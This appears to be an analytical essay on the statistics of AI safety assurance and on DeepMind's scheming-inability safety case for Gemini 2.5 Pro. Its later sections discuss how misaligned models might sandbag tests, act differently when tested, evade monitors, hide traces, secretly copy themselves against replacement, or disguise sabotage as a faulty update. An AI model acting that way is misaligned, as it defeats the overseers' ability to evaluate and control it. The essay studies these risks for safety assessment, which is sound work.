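Walley's model gives lower figures because its most pessimistic priors give S almost no probability before testing. Assessors who use it don't have to defend a value for c, but they do have to defend one for s, and the result is sensitive to that choice. Raising the lowest probability of S to 0.95 takes about 3,000 clean tasks with s = 1, 4,700 with s = 2 and 15,700 with s = 10. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), which concerns faults that disable several components at once, concludes that with s = 2 the probabilities change too fast when the data contain no events of some kind, and a clean safety record contains no failures. Beta priors also exclude the awkward prior that puts all its probability next to b, and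 assessors who use the model should be willing to justify that exclusion.

### Where the starting confidence comes from

Conservative Bayesian inference relies on c, the probability that the rate is at most e. This is a stronger claim than S, so assessors who can't defend a prior for S may also be unable to defend a value for c. The problem is partly eased because they need only a lower limit. The lowest probability of S rises with c, so "at least 0.7" gives the same lowest probability as "exactly 0.7". *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) suggests intervals for the starting probabilities as a topic for future work. In the formula above, assessors could use the bottom of the interval.

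They still need evidence for that limit. Zhao and colleagues propose asking what fraction of similar systems, developed and checked in a similar way, later met the same goal. Zhao and colleagues also suggest relying on simple safety components that engineers can verify by conventional methods. For an office assistant, such a component might be an ordinary program that blocks every payment and deletion until a person approves it. S would then be a claim about the assistant and the program together, and most of the confidence could come from the program.

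Track records from other industries are a reason to be modest about safety claims. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly wrong an assessment made before operation can be. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) adds that expensive analyses often turn out to be wrong even when no one is dishonest. In a 2023 talk, Strigini recommended studying how often each type of claim had failed in the past. If one in ten had failed, a new claim of that type would deserve a c of about 0.9. Navaie pointed out that AI alignment lacks such base rates.

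The choice of c affects the amount of testing less than one might expect, because the number of tests depends on the logarithm of the starting odds. With e = 0.0001 and b = 0.001, raising the lowest probability of safety to 0.95 takes 830 clean tasks if c is 0.9, 3,270 if it is 0.5 and 5,710 if it is 0.1. Moving e closer to b can add far more tests. Assessors who are unsure of c can therefore choose a low value, provided they have some real reason to think the rate may be well below the limit. They must also base c on something other than the tests, or they will count the same evidence twice.

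### Whether the tests resemble deployment

All the calculations so far assume that the model fails as often in the tests as it will in use. Bishop and colleagues state that a figure of this kind requires testers to choose each case with the same probability as it has in operation, and the procedure that judges the results to make no mistakes. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, calls the distribution of tasks and conditions in real use the "operational profile" and points out that more tests reduce sampling error but do not correct a biased judge or a test set that differs from this profile.

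A model's success rate can depend heavily on the choice of profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asked both kinds of question equally often would see a success rate of about 73%. The paper's method combines sets of beta priors with explicit weights for each kind of task to produce lower and upper bounds on reliability. It covers only tasks that each start in a fresh session, so it doesn't apply to an assistant that remembers earlier work or carries out long chains of dependent steps.

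Safety testers often choose difficult tasks because they want to find faults. This can make passed tests stronger or weaker evidence of safety, depending on how often tempting situations occur in the tests compared with deployment. If they are ten times rarer in the tests, so that a model's failure rate there is a tenth of its rate in deployment, the 3,000 clean tasks raise the lowest probability of S from 0.7 to only 0.753. If they are ten times more common in the tests, 300 clean tasks are as strong evidence as 3,000 would be at the deployment frequency. Zhao notes that statisticians can correct for a deliberately difficult sample by reweighting its results, but only if they know how the frequencies differ.

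Assessors who are unsure whether the tests match deployment can assign a probability to the match. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven safely in one city and is moving to another. Let φ be the probability that the second city is no more dangerous for the car than the first. If φ is 1, every mile in the first city counts in the second. A car that has completed the 69 million miles needs about 19 million more in the new city if φ is 0.99, and about 170 million more if φ is 0.8. The same mathematics applies to a car whose software has changed.

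Their theorem also applies to a model that moves from tests to deployment. If the assessors in the running example are 95% confident (φ = 0.95) that the model will misbehave no more often in use than in the tests, the lowest probability of S after 3,000 clean tasks is 0.881 instead of 0.972. It peaks at 0.887 at about 4,000 tasks and falls to 0.827 by 10,000. It falls, much as it did for correlated tests, because a very long clean record makes it more probable that the tests were easier than real use. No number of such tests can raise the lowest probability to 0.9, so the assessors would do better to make the tests more like real use than to run more of them. One reason to keep φ below 1 is that a model may recognise tests and behave well only in them.

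Navaie objects more generally that no finite programme of tests can settle a capable AI model's probability of failure, because its inputs and outputs are effectively unlimited. This is right about a claim that the model will never fail. It is too strong against a claim about the average failure rate under a stated operational profile, because a random sample can estimate an average without covering every case. The objection applies again if nobody can state the profile, if users start giving the model tasks that the testers never sampled, or if some failures are so much worse than others that an average rate is the wrong thing to limit.

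### Thresholds for release

Suppose that releasing a safe model has a benefit of G, releasing an unsafe one does harm of L, and withholding the model has a value of 0. An assessor who assigns a single probability p to the model being safe should release it if pG exceeds (1 − p)L, or equivalently if p exceeds L/(G + L). If the harm is 19 times the benefit, this threshold is 0.95.

An assessor with a credal set can apply the same threshold to the lower probability. This follows from Γ-maximin, the rule that selects the option whose worst expected value is highest. Salako and Muhammad describe accepting or rejecting software on its worst-case probability as a special case of that rule. The assessor could instead average the priors and apply the threshold to the resulting probability.

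The two procedures can require very different amounts of testing. Suppose three assessors give probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 to a rate of 0.0001, an average of 0.5, and each puts the remaining probability on a rate just above b = 0.001. A fourth assessor then joins and gives the 0.0001 rate a probability of 0.01. The table shows how many clean tasks each procedure requires before release.

| Threshold of 0.95 applied to | Three assessors | Four assessors |
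|---|---|---|
| The average prior | 3,270 | 3,826 |
| The lower probability | 5,710 | 8,373 |

After 4,000 clean tasks, a panel that averages its priors would release the model in either case. The assessor whose prior probability of safety was 0.1 would still think there was about a 20% chance that the model was unsafe. Under the lower-probability threshold, the most pessimistic assessor's prior determines when testing can stop, even if the others have little trust in her judgement.

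A single smooth prior can also hide how much the result depends on its exact shape. Salako and Muhammad consider a requirement that software have about a 99% probability of handling its next 46 demands without failure. With a uniform prior, the software meets this requirement after 4,602 test demands without failure. They then find the worst prior that gives the same probabilities as the uniform prior to three ranges of failure rate. With that prior, the number rises to 46,861. An assessor who could defend only those three probabilities but used the uniform prior would skip about nine tenths of the testing by relying on assumptions she could not defend.

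Which prior is worst also depends on the claim being assessed. In the running example, the prior that gives S the lowest probability after 3,000 clean tasks gives an expected failure rate of 0.000125. Another prior gives the highest expected rate, 0.000146, but makes S certain because it puts all its probability on rates below b. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst prior for one quantity to calculate another leads to unjustified optimism. A developer who promises few failures in total and a regulator who wants a high probability of a low failure rate therefore need separate calculations.

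Critics of the lower-probability threshold can object that 0.95 already allows for the harm of releasing an unsafe model, so applying it to the most pessimistic prior counts caution twice. This is a good objection where withholding a safe model does serious harm, or where the assessors have good grounds for the weights in their average. It is weaker where they can't agree on weights and a release would be hard to reverse, because the lower probability, unlike the average, doesn't depend on weights they can't justify.

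The three assessors could stage the release, allowing a limited one after 3,270 clean tasks, when the average reaches 0.95, and a full one after 2,440 more, when the lower probability also reaches 0.95. The additional tasks would come from the limited release and would count only if the developer left the model unchanged and somebody checked each task for severe actions. Strigini makes the related point that a cautious estimate of risk improves as a system operates safely.

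## The evidence in a published safety case, weighed claim by claim

Published safety cases use several kinds of evidence besides a count of clean tasks. Assessors can judge any kind by asking how likely the same result would be if the model were unsafe. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is a useful example because six outside reviewers examined it and gave a verdict on each claim about its tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the review and its findings.

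### How an unsafe model could produce each kind of evidence

A model passes a capability test for a dangerous ability by doing badly, and the developer then argues that it is unable to cause the harm. An unsafe model can pass if the tasks are too narrow to bring out the ability, or if testers give it worse tools than its users will have. It can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The choice of tasks may also be unintentionally biased. Barrett and colleagues warn that developers who expect their model to be safe may pick tasks that are less likely to elicit the ability being tested.

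Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do. Many describe a situation and ask the model how it would act. One benchmark casts the model as a babysitter who can either keep a child safe or expose the child to something lethal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that safe answers from a model do not guarantee safe behaviour from an agent, which is a model combined with software that lets it act. A questionnaire might tell a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent might find the same news in one email among others about lunch plans and fire safety policy. It would have to notice the email, work out that it mattered and think of copying itself without being prompted. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary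 and that it is still an open question whether answers predict an agent's behaviour.

A red team, which attacks a model to find its failures, may find nothing in an unsafe model because it had too little time, access or skill. If the team would find a serious flaw in 80% of unsafe models, and safe models have no such flaw, then finding nothing is five times as likely when the model is safe, a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of safety. Developers could estimate this detection rate by planting known flaws and counting how many the team finds. Outsiders can also look for flaws in the safety case itself. Barrett and colleagues mention an external review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. One participant thought the review succeeded partly because the reviewers had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

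An incident record may be clean because nobody detected or disclosed the incidents, or it may cover the wrong system. One step in Barrett and colleagues' hypothetical safety case starts from the claim that no new type of cyberattack has ever caused losses above $1 billion within seven days of its detection, and concludes that a new type using AI would not either. But the record covers attacks made without the new model, so it would look the same whether or not the model was dangerous.

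Process evidence concerns how the developer worked, such as whether its staff were competent and whether anyone had the authority to stop a release. A careful developer can still produce an unsafe model. Standards for cars and aircraft software specify how much safety work a given level of risk requires, but Barrett and colleagues point out that no such standard exists for the most capable AI models. Process evidence is therefore weak support for safety on its own, though it can make other evidence more relevant. For example, if a developer strictly controls changes, assessors have more reason to think that the model people use is the one that passed the tests.

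### How Assurance 2.0 weighs evidence

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced in a 2020 manifesto of the same name. Bloomfield also co-wrote the review, so it is not an independent test of the method.

A safety case in Assurance 2.0 is a tree in which the top claim rests on narrower claims and the lowest claims rest on evidence. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) requires that no credible doubt remain that could change the decision. An unresolved defeater leaves the claim it affects, and every claim above it, unsupported. Developers may accept some doubts as residual risks, but they must assess those risks and record their decision.

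Evidence rarely makes a claim certain. Assurance 2.0 therefore asks assessors to weigh the evidence and, if it is weighty enough, to treat the claim as true in the rest of the argument. The evidence E must itself raise the probability of the claim C, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend measures of incremental confirmation from philosophy, including these three:

$$\text{Keynes: } \log\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(C)}\qquad \text{Eells: } P(C\mid E)-P(C)\qquad \text{Good: } \log\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid\neg C)}$$

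The table applies them to a pass in the running example, where the likelihood ratio is 2.5, using natural logarithms.

| Prior for S | After a pass | Keynes | Eells | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.217 | 0.78 | 0.117 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.714 | 0.36 | 0.214 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.957 | 0.06 | 0.057 | 0.92 |

All three measures are positive exactly when the evidence raises the probability of the claim, so the choice of measure doesn't affect whether a pass superconfirms S, but it does affect how weighty the pass is. By Keynes's measure, the pass is weightiest for the assessor with the lowest prior, and by Eells's measure, it is weightiest for the one with the middle prior. If a credal set contains all three priors, the pass could therefore meet a threshold under one member and miss it under another. Good's measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so it has the same value under every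 member as long as they all share the likelihoods. Barrett and colleagues note that Bloomfield and Rushby give neither a threshold nor a procedure for obtaining the probabilities.

### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their safety case in May 2025. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Its top claim is that the model could not cause severe harm in a given deployment even if it were misaligned. DeepMind therefore does not have to show that the model has acceptable goals, which would be harder.

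The argument has two branches:

- **What severe harm requires.** A misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is knowledge of what the model is and where it is running, together with the ability to use that knowledge.
- **What the model lacks.** Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both of these abilities.

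DeepMind supported the second branch with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. One stealth test requires the model to do something subversive and then remove the traces. Another requires it to phrase prohibited content so that an automatic monitor misses it. The other three involve breaking rules strategically over a long task, dealing with a pattern of oversight, and steering a person towards a bad decision. In nine of the awareness tests, the model must infer that it can finish its task only by changing a configuration file. The remaining two require it to repair a broken tool and to find information in logs.

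Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than people on the most informative stealth tests and generally failed the awareness tests. The results on influencing decisions were less reassuring. According to the reviewers, DeepMind's figures show that current models can sway people's decisions undetected 35–56% of the time.

DeepMind acknowledged that the tests might be too hard or too specific, that the comparison with people used few participants and gave noisy results, and that the model might have been sandbagging. It expected the safety case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months.

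### The reviewers' verdicts

The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Two of them weighed the test results by asking whether each result was more likely if a claim was true than if it was false. They used five categories: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation.

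| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate confirmation |
| The model does worse than people on the stealth tests | Moderate confirmation |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak confirmation |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak confirmation |
| The model fails the awareness tests | Moderate confirmation |
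| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak confirmation |

They also found moderate confirmation that current models do not reliably show the behaviours the awareness tests measure. They found only weak confirmation that the models lack the stealth or situational awareness that would matter in deployment.

The gap between the narrow and broad claims has several causes. DeepMind mostly tested the model by itself, whereas a deployed system may include tools, memory and other software that make up for its weaknesses. The eleven awareness tests also overlap so much that the reviewers count them as about three. A model that understands its situation could still fail them because it gives up easily or uses tools badly. Developers are trying to improve both persistence and tool use, so failures for those reasons are not very reassuring.

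The reviewers are less clear about the tests on oversight patterns and on influencing decisions. They treat the results in one place as barely more likely if the model lacks stealth than under rival explanations, but elsewhere count them as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. The difference is small, but it determines whether those tests can superconfirm the claim.

The reviewers think the possibility of sandbagging could by itself undermine DeepMind's use of its tests. They are right by the standard of Assurance 2.0, because the doubt is credible and DeepMind did not resolve it. In probabilistic terms, however, the possibility of sandbagging limits the strength of the evidence without making it worthless. As with models that never defect in tests, a 10% chance that a stealthy model always sandbags caps the likelihood ratio of low scores at 10, and an 80% chance caps it at 1.25. The review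 would have been more useful to a decision-maker if the reviewers had said which probability they considered closer to the truth.

The reviewers also challenge the first branch. DeepMind assumes that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and infers that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers cite two software failures that caused large losses without anyone needing to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty code sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

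Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion minimum for severe financial harm. CrowdStrike's faulty update is the better example. It was an accident, and DeepMind could reply that its argument concerns deliberate scheming, but a misaligned model could try to make sabotage look like an ordinary faulty update, which might take much less than top human-level stealth. A perfect score on all sixteen tests would not answer this objection, because the tests measure what the model can do and the objection is about how much ability it would need.

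The reviewers go further and argue that behavioural tests alone cannot support a decision with such high stakes. Other industries often require the probability of catastrophic failure to be around one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing that with 95% confidence would take three billion tests without a failure. This is a strong objection to relying on tests alone, although the one-in-a-billion figure may not suit AI, and Navaie uses it only as an analogy.

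### Whether the weighing was worth doing

The two people who weighed the evidence valued the exercise because it made them look at the evidence from different angles. But they reported that "the outputs were not directly useful" and recommended the exercise only if time permits. They gave no numbers in their main text because the likelihoods were highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They said the main disputes were about whether the tests measure the right ability and whether the results carry over to deployment.

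These are good reasons not to publish one precise likelihood ratio, but they do not rule out publishing a range. Suppose "weak confirmation" means a likelihood ratio between 1.1 and 2. An assessor with a prior of 0.5 would then move to a probability between 0.524 and 0.667, and could see that the evidence was insufficient for a release threshold of 0.95. Without a range, two readers may understand "weak" differently. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recall that different interpretations of the phrase "fair chance" contributed to the failure of the Bay of Pigs invasion. They also warn against relying too heavily on numbers. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty, despite their engineers' serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

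### Why support for one claim may not reach the next

A safety case needs evidence to support its top claim, but most evidence bears directly only on claims near the bottom. A test result can confirm a narrow claim, and the narrow claim can confirm a broader one, without the result confirming the broader claim. Suppose a fair die is rolled. Learning that the roll was 1 or 2 raises the probability of "2 or 3" from 1/3 to 1/2. Learning that it was 2 or 3 raises the probability of "3 or 4" from 1/3 to 1/2. But learning that it was 1 or 2 lowers the probability of "3 or 4" from 1/3 to 0.

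The problem remains even if the narrow claim logically guarantees the broader one. With a fair die, a roll of 2 guarantees a roll from 2 to 5. Learning that the roll was 1 or 2 raises the probability of a 2 from 1/6 to 1/2, but the probability of a roll from 2 to 5 falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Deductive steps, the kind preferred in Assurance 2.0, therefore do not preserve incremental confirmation. They do preserve absolute confirmation, so if evidence gives the narrow claim a probability of 0.95, the broader claim must have a probability of at least 0.95.

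Something similar could happen in DeepMind's second branch. The argument needs the model to lack at least one of two abilities, stealth and situational awareness, so it is enough that the model lacks stealth. Suppose that models without stealth always score low on the stealth tests, models with stealth but no situational awareness score low 20% of the time, and models with both abilities recognise the tests and always score low on purpose. The priors in this example are hypothetical.

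| Kind of model | Prior | P(low scores) | After low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither ability | 0.6 | 1 | 0.652 |
| Awareness only | 0.2 | 1 | 0.217 |
| Stealth only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.022 |
| Both abilities | 0.1 | 1 | 0.109 |

Low scores raise the probability that the model lacks stealth from 0.8 to 0.870, but they lower the probability that it lacks stealth, awareness or both from 0.9 to 0.891. This happens because low scores mainly rule out models that have stealth without awareness, and DeepMind's first branch implies that those models cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

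The fall disappears if models with both abilities get low scores less than about 91% of the time. Suppose the probability functions in a credal set differ only in this figure, with some above 91% and others below it. Low scores then superconfirm "the model lacks stealth", but their confirmation of the claim DeepMind needs is indeterminate.

Confirmation does carry over if the evidence affects the broader claim only through the narrow one. Let L be the narrow claim and T the broader one. If E is independent of T both given L and given "not L", then

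$$P(T\mid E)-P(T)=[P(T\mid L)-P(T\mid\neg L)]\,[P(L\mid E)-P(L)]$$

The first factor, which cannot exceed 1, measures how much the truth of the narrow claim matters to the broader one. Suppose low scores raise the probability that a model lacks stealth on the tests from 0.5 to 0.8. Suppose also that the probability that it lacks deployment-relevant stealth is 0.7 if the narrow claim is true and 0.5 if it is false. The probability of the broader claim then rises by only 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Moderate confirmation of a narrow claim can thus become weak confirmation of a broad one, as in the reviewers' verdicts.

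The condition fails in the sandbagging example because low scores are also evidence about awareness. Testers can make the condition more plausible by checking for sandbagging separately, so that low scores are more likely to reflect a lack of ability.

### Confidence across many claims

Even if the evidence strongly supports each claim in a safety case, the claims may not all be true. Suppose the top claim requires ten others, each with a probability of 0.95. If the ten are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If assessors know nothing about how the claims depend on each other, they can use a credal set that allows every kind of dependence. The probability that all ten are true then has a lower value of 0.50, if no two claims can fail together, and an upper value of 0.95, if all ten fail in the same circumstances.

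Barrett and colleagues tried both calculations on part of a cyber misuse case. The claim was that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. This required detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five more and shutting the model down within another. For illustration, they gave these three claims probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 given the evidence, and also assigned probabilities to four supporting assumptions. Multiplying all seven probabilities gave a confidence of about 0.2 in the seven-day claim, while adding up the doubts gave a lower bound of zero. Small doubts matter a great deal even in a short argument, as their earlier result of 99.3% per component suggests.

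The probabilities were hard to obtain. Barrett and colleagues asked 50 copies of a small OpenAI language model, each playing an expert, to estimate how likely various defeaters were to hold. The average estimate was 69% for the concern that serious attacks may go undisclosed and 67% for the concern that developers have incentives not to shut a model down. The averages varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points between repeated runs, but consistent answers may still be wrong because copies of one model share its mistakes. In 19 interviews with safety-case practitioners that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 practitioners had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

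Bloomfield and Rushby previously proposed multiplying confidences or adding doubts, but in their 2025 report they no longer recommend either method for general use. Both methods lower confidence as an argument gets longer, so a developer who spells out an assumption appears to have a weaker case than one who leaves it unstated. Both also ignore why an argument has several parts, even when these are separate legs that support the same conclusion. Their new method uses different formulas for different kinds of argument step and keeps the old calculations for the cases they suit.

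DeepMind's safety case shows why it matters whether a step needs all of its claims to be true or only one. Suppose assessors are 90% confident that the model lacks stealth and 90% confident that it lacks situational awareness. If severe harm requires both abilities, the model only has to lack one of them to rule out that harm. The probability that it lacks at least one is 0.99 if the two claims are independent, but could be as low as 0.90 if they are not. Assuming independence would be optimistic, because a model that deliberately underperforms on one set of tests may well do the same on the other.

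The reviewers argue that either ability might be enough for severe harm. A model without situational awareness could get the information it needs from its instructions, and a model without stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight. If they are right, the model has to lack both abilities. The probability that it does is 0.81 if the claims are independent and between 0.80 and 0.90 otherwise. DeepMind would therefore need considerably more evidence to argue for both claims, as the reviewers recommend.

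### What developers say a pass supports

Developers do not always say which of these claims a result is meant to support. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind's public summary of the model, cites the safety case and reports that an experimental version did not reach the alert threshold for dangerous capabilities. DeepMind sets that threshold low enough that it also treats a pass as evidence that models developed before the next regular round of tests will lack those capabilities. The reviewers object that DeepMind is meanwhile working to improve planning and other useful skills that stealth depends on. They could not tell whether the safety case had contributed to the decision to deploy the model or was only research.

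Anthropic's more recent documents describe the limits of tests in more detail, but they still omit important information. The system card for Mythos 5.2 reports how often recognising a test influenced the model's choices. But, as cheema complained, it says little about how this affected the results, so a reader cannot work out how likely an unsafe model would have been to pass.

Outside checks can help, but they seem to be rare in AI safety research. In a pilot study of ten AI alignment papers, Navaie found that none cited an independent replication, audit or red-team study of its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations. Only one person classified the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share with an independent check could be as high as 28%.

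Developers could make such checks easier by stating, for each test, the narrowest claim the result supports and the reasons for extending it to deployment. The reviewers also ask them to explain how they chose their pass thresholds, what they did to prevent sandbagging, and what evidence would overturn their conclusion. Developers should also give a range for the probability that an unsafe model would pass, because without it assessors cannot calculate how much a pass should change their minds.
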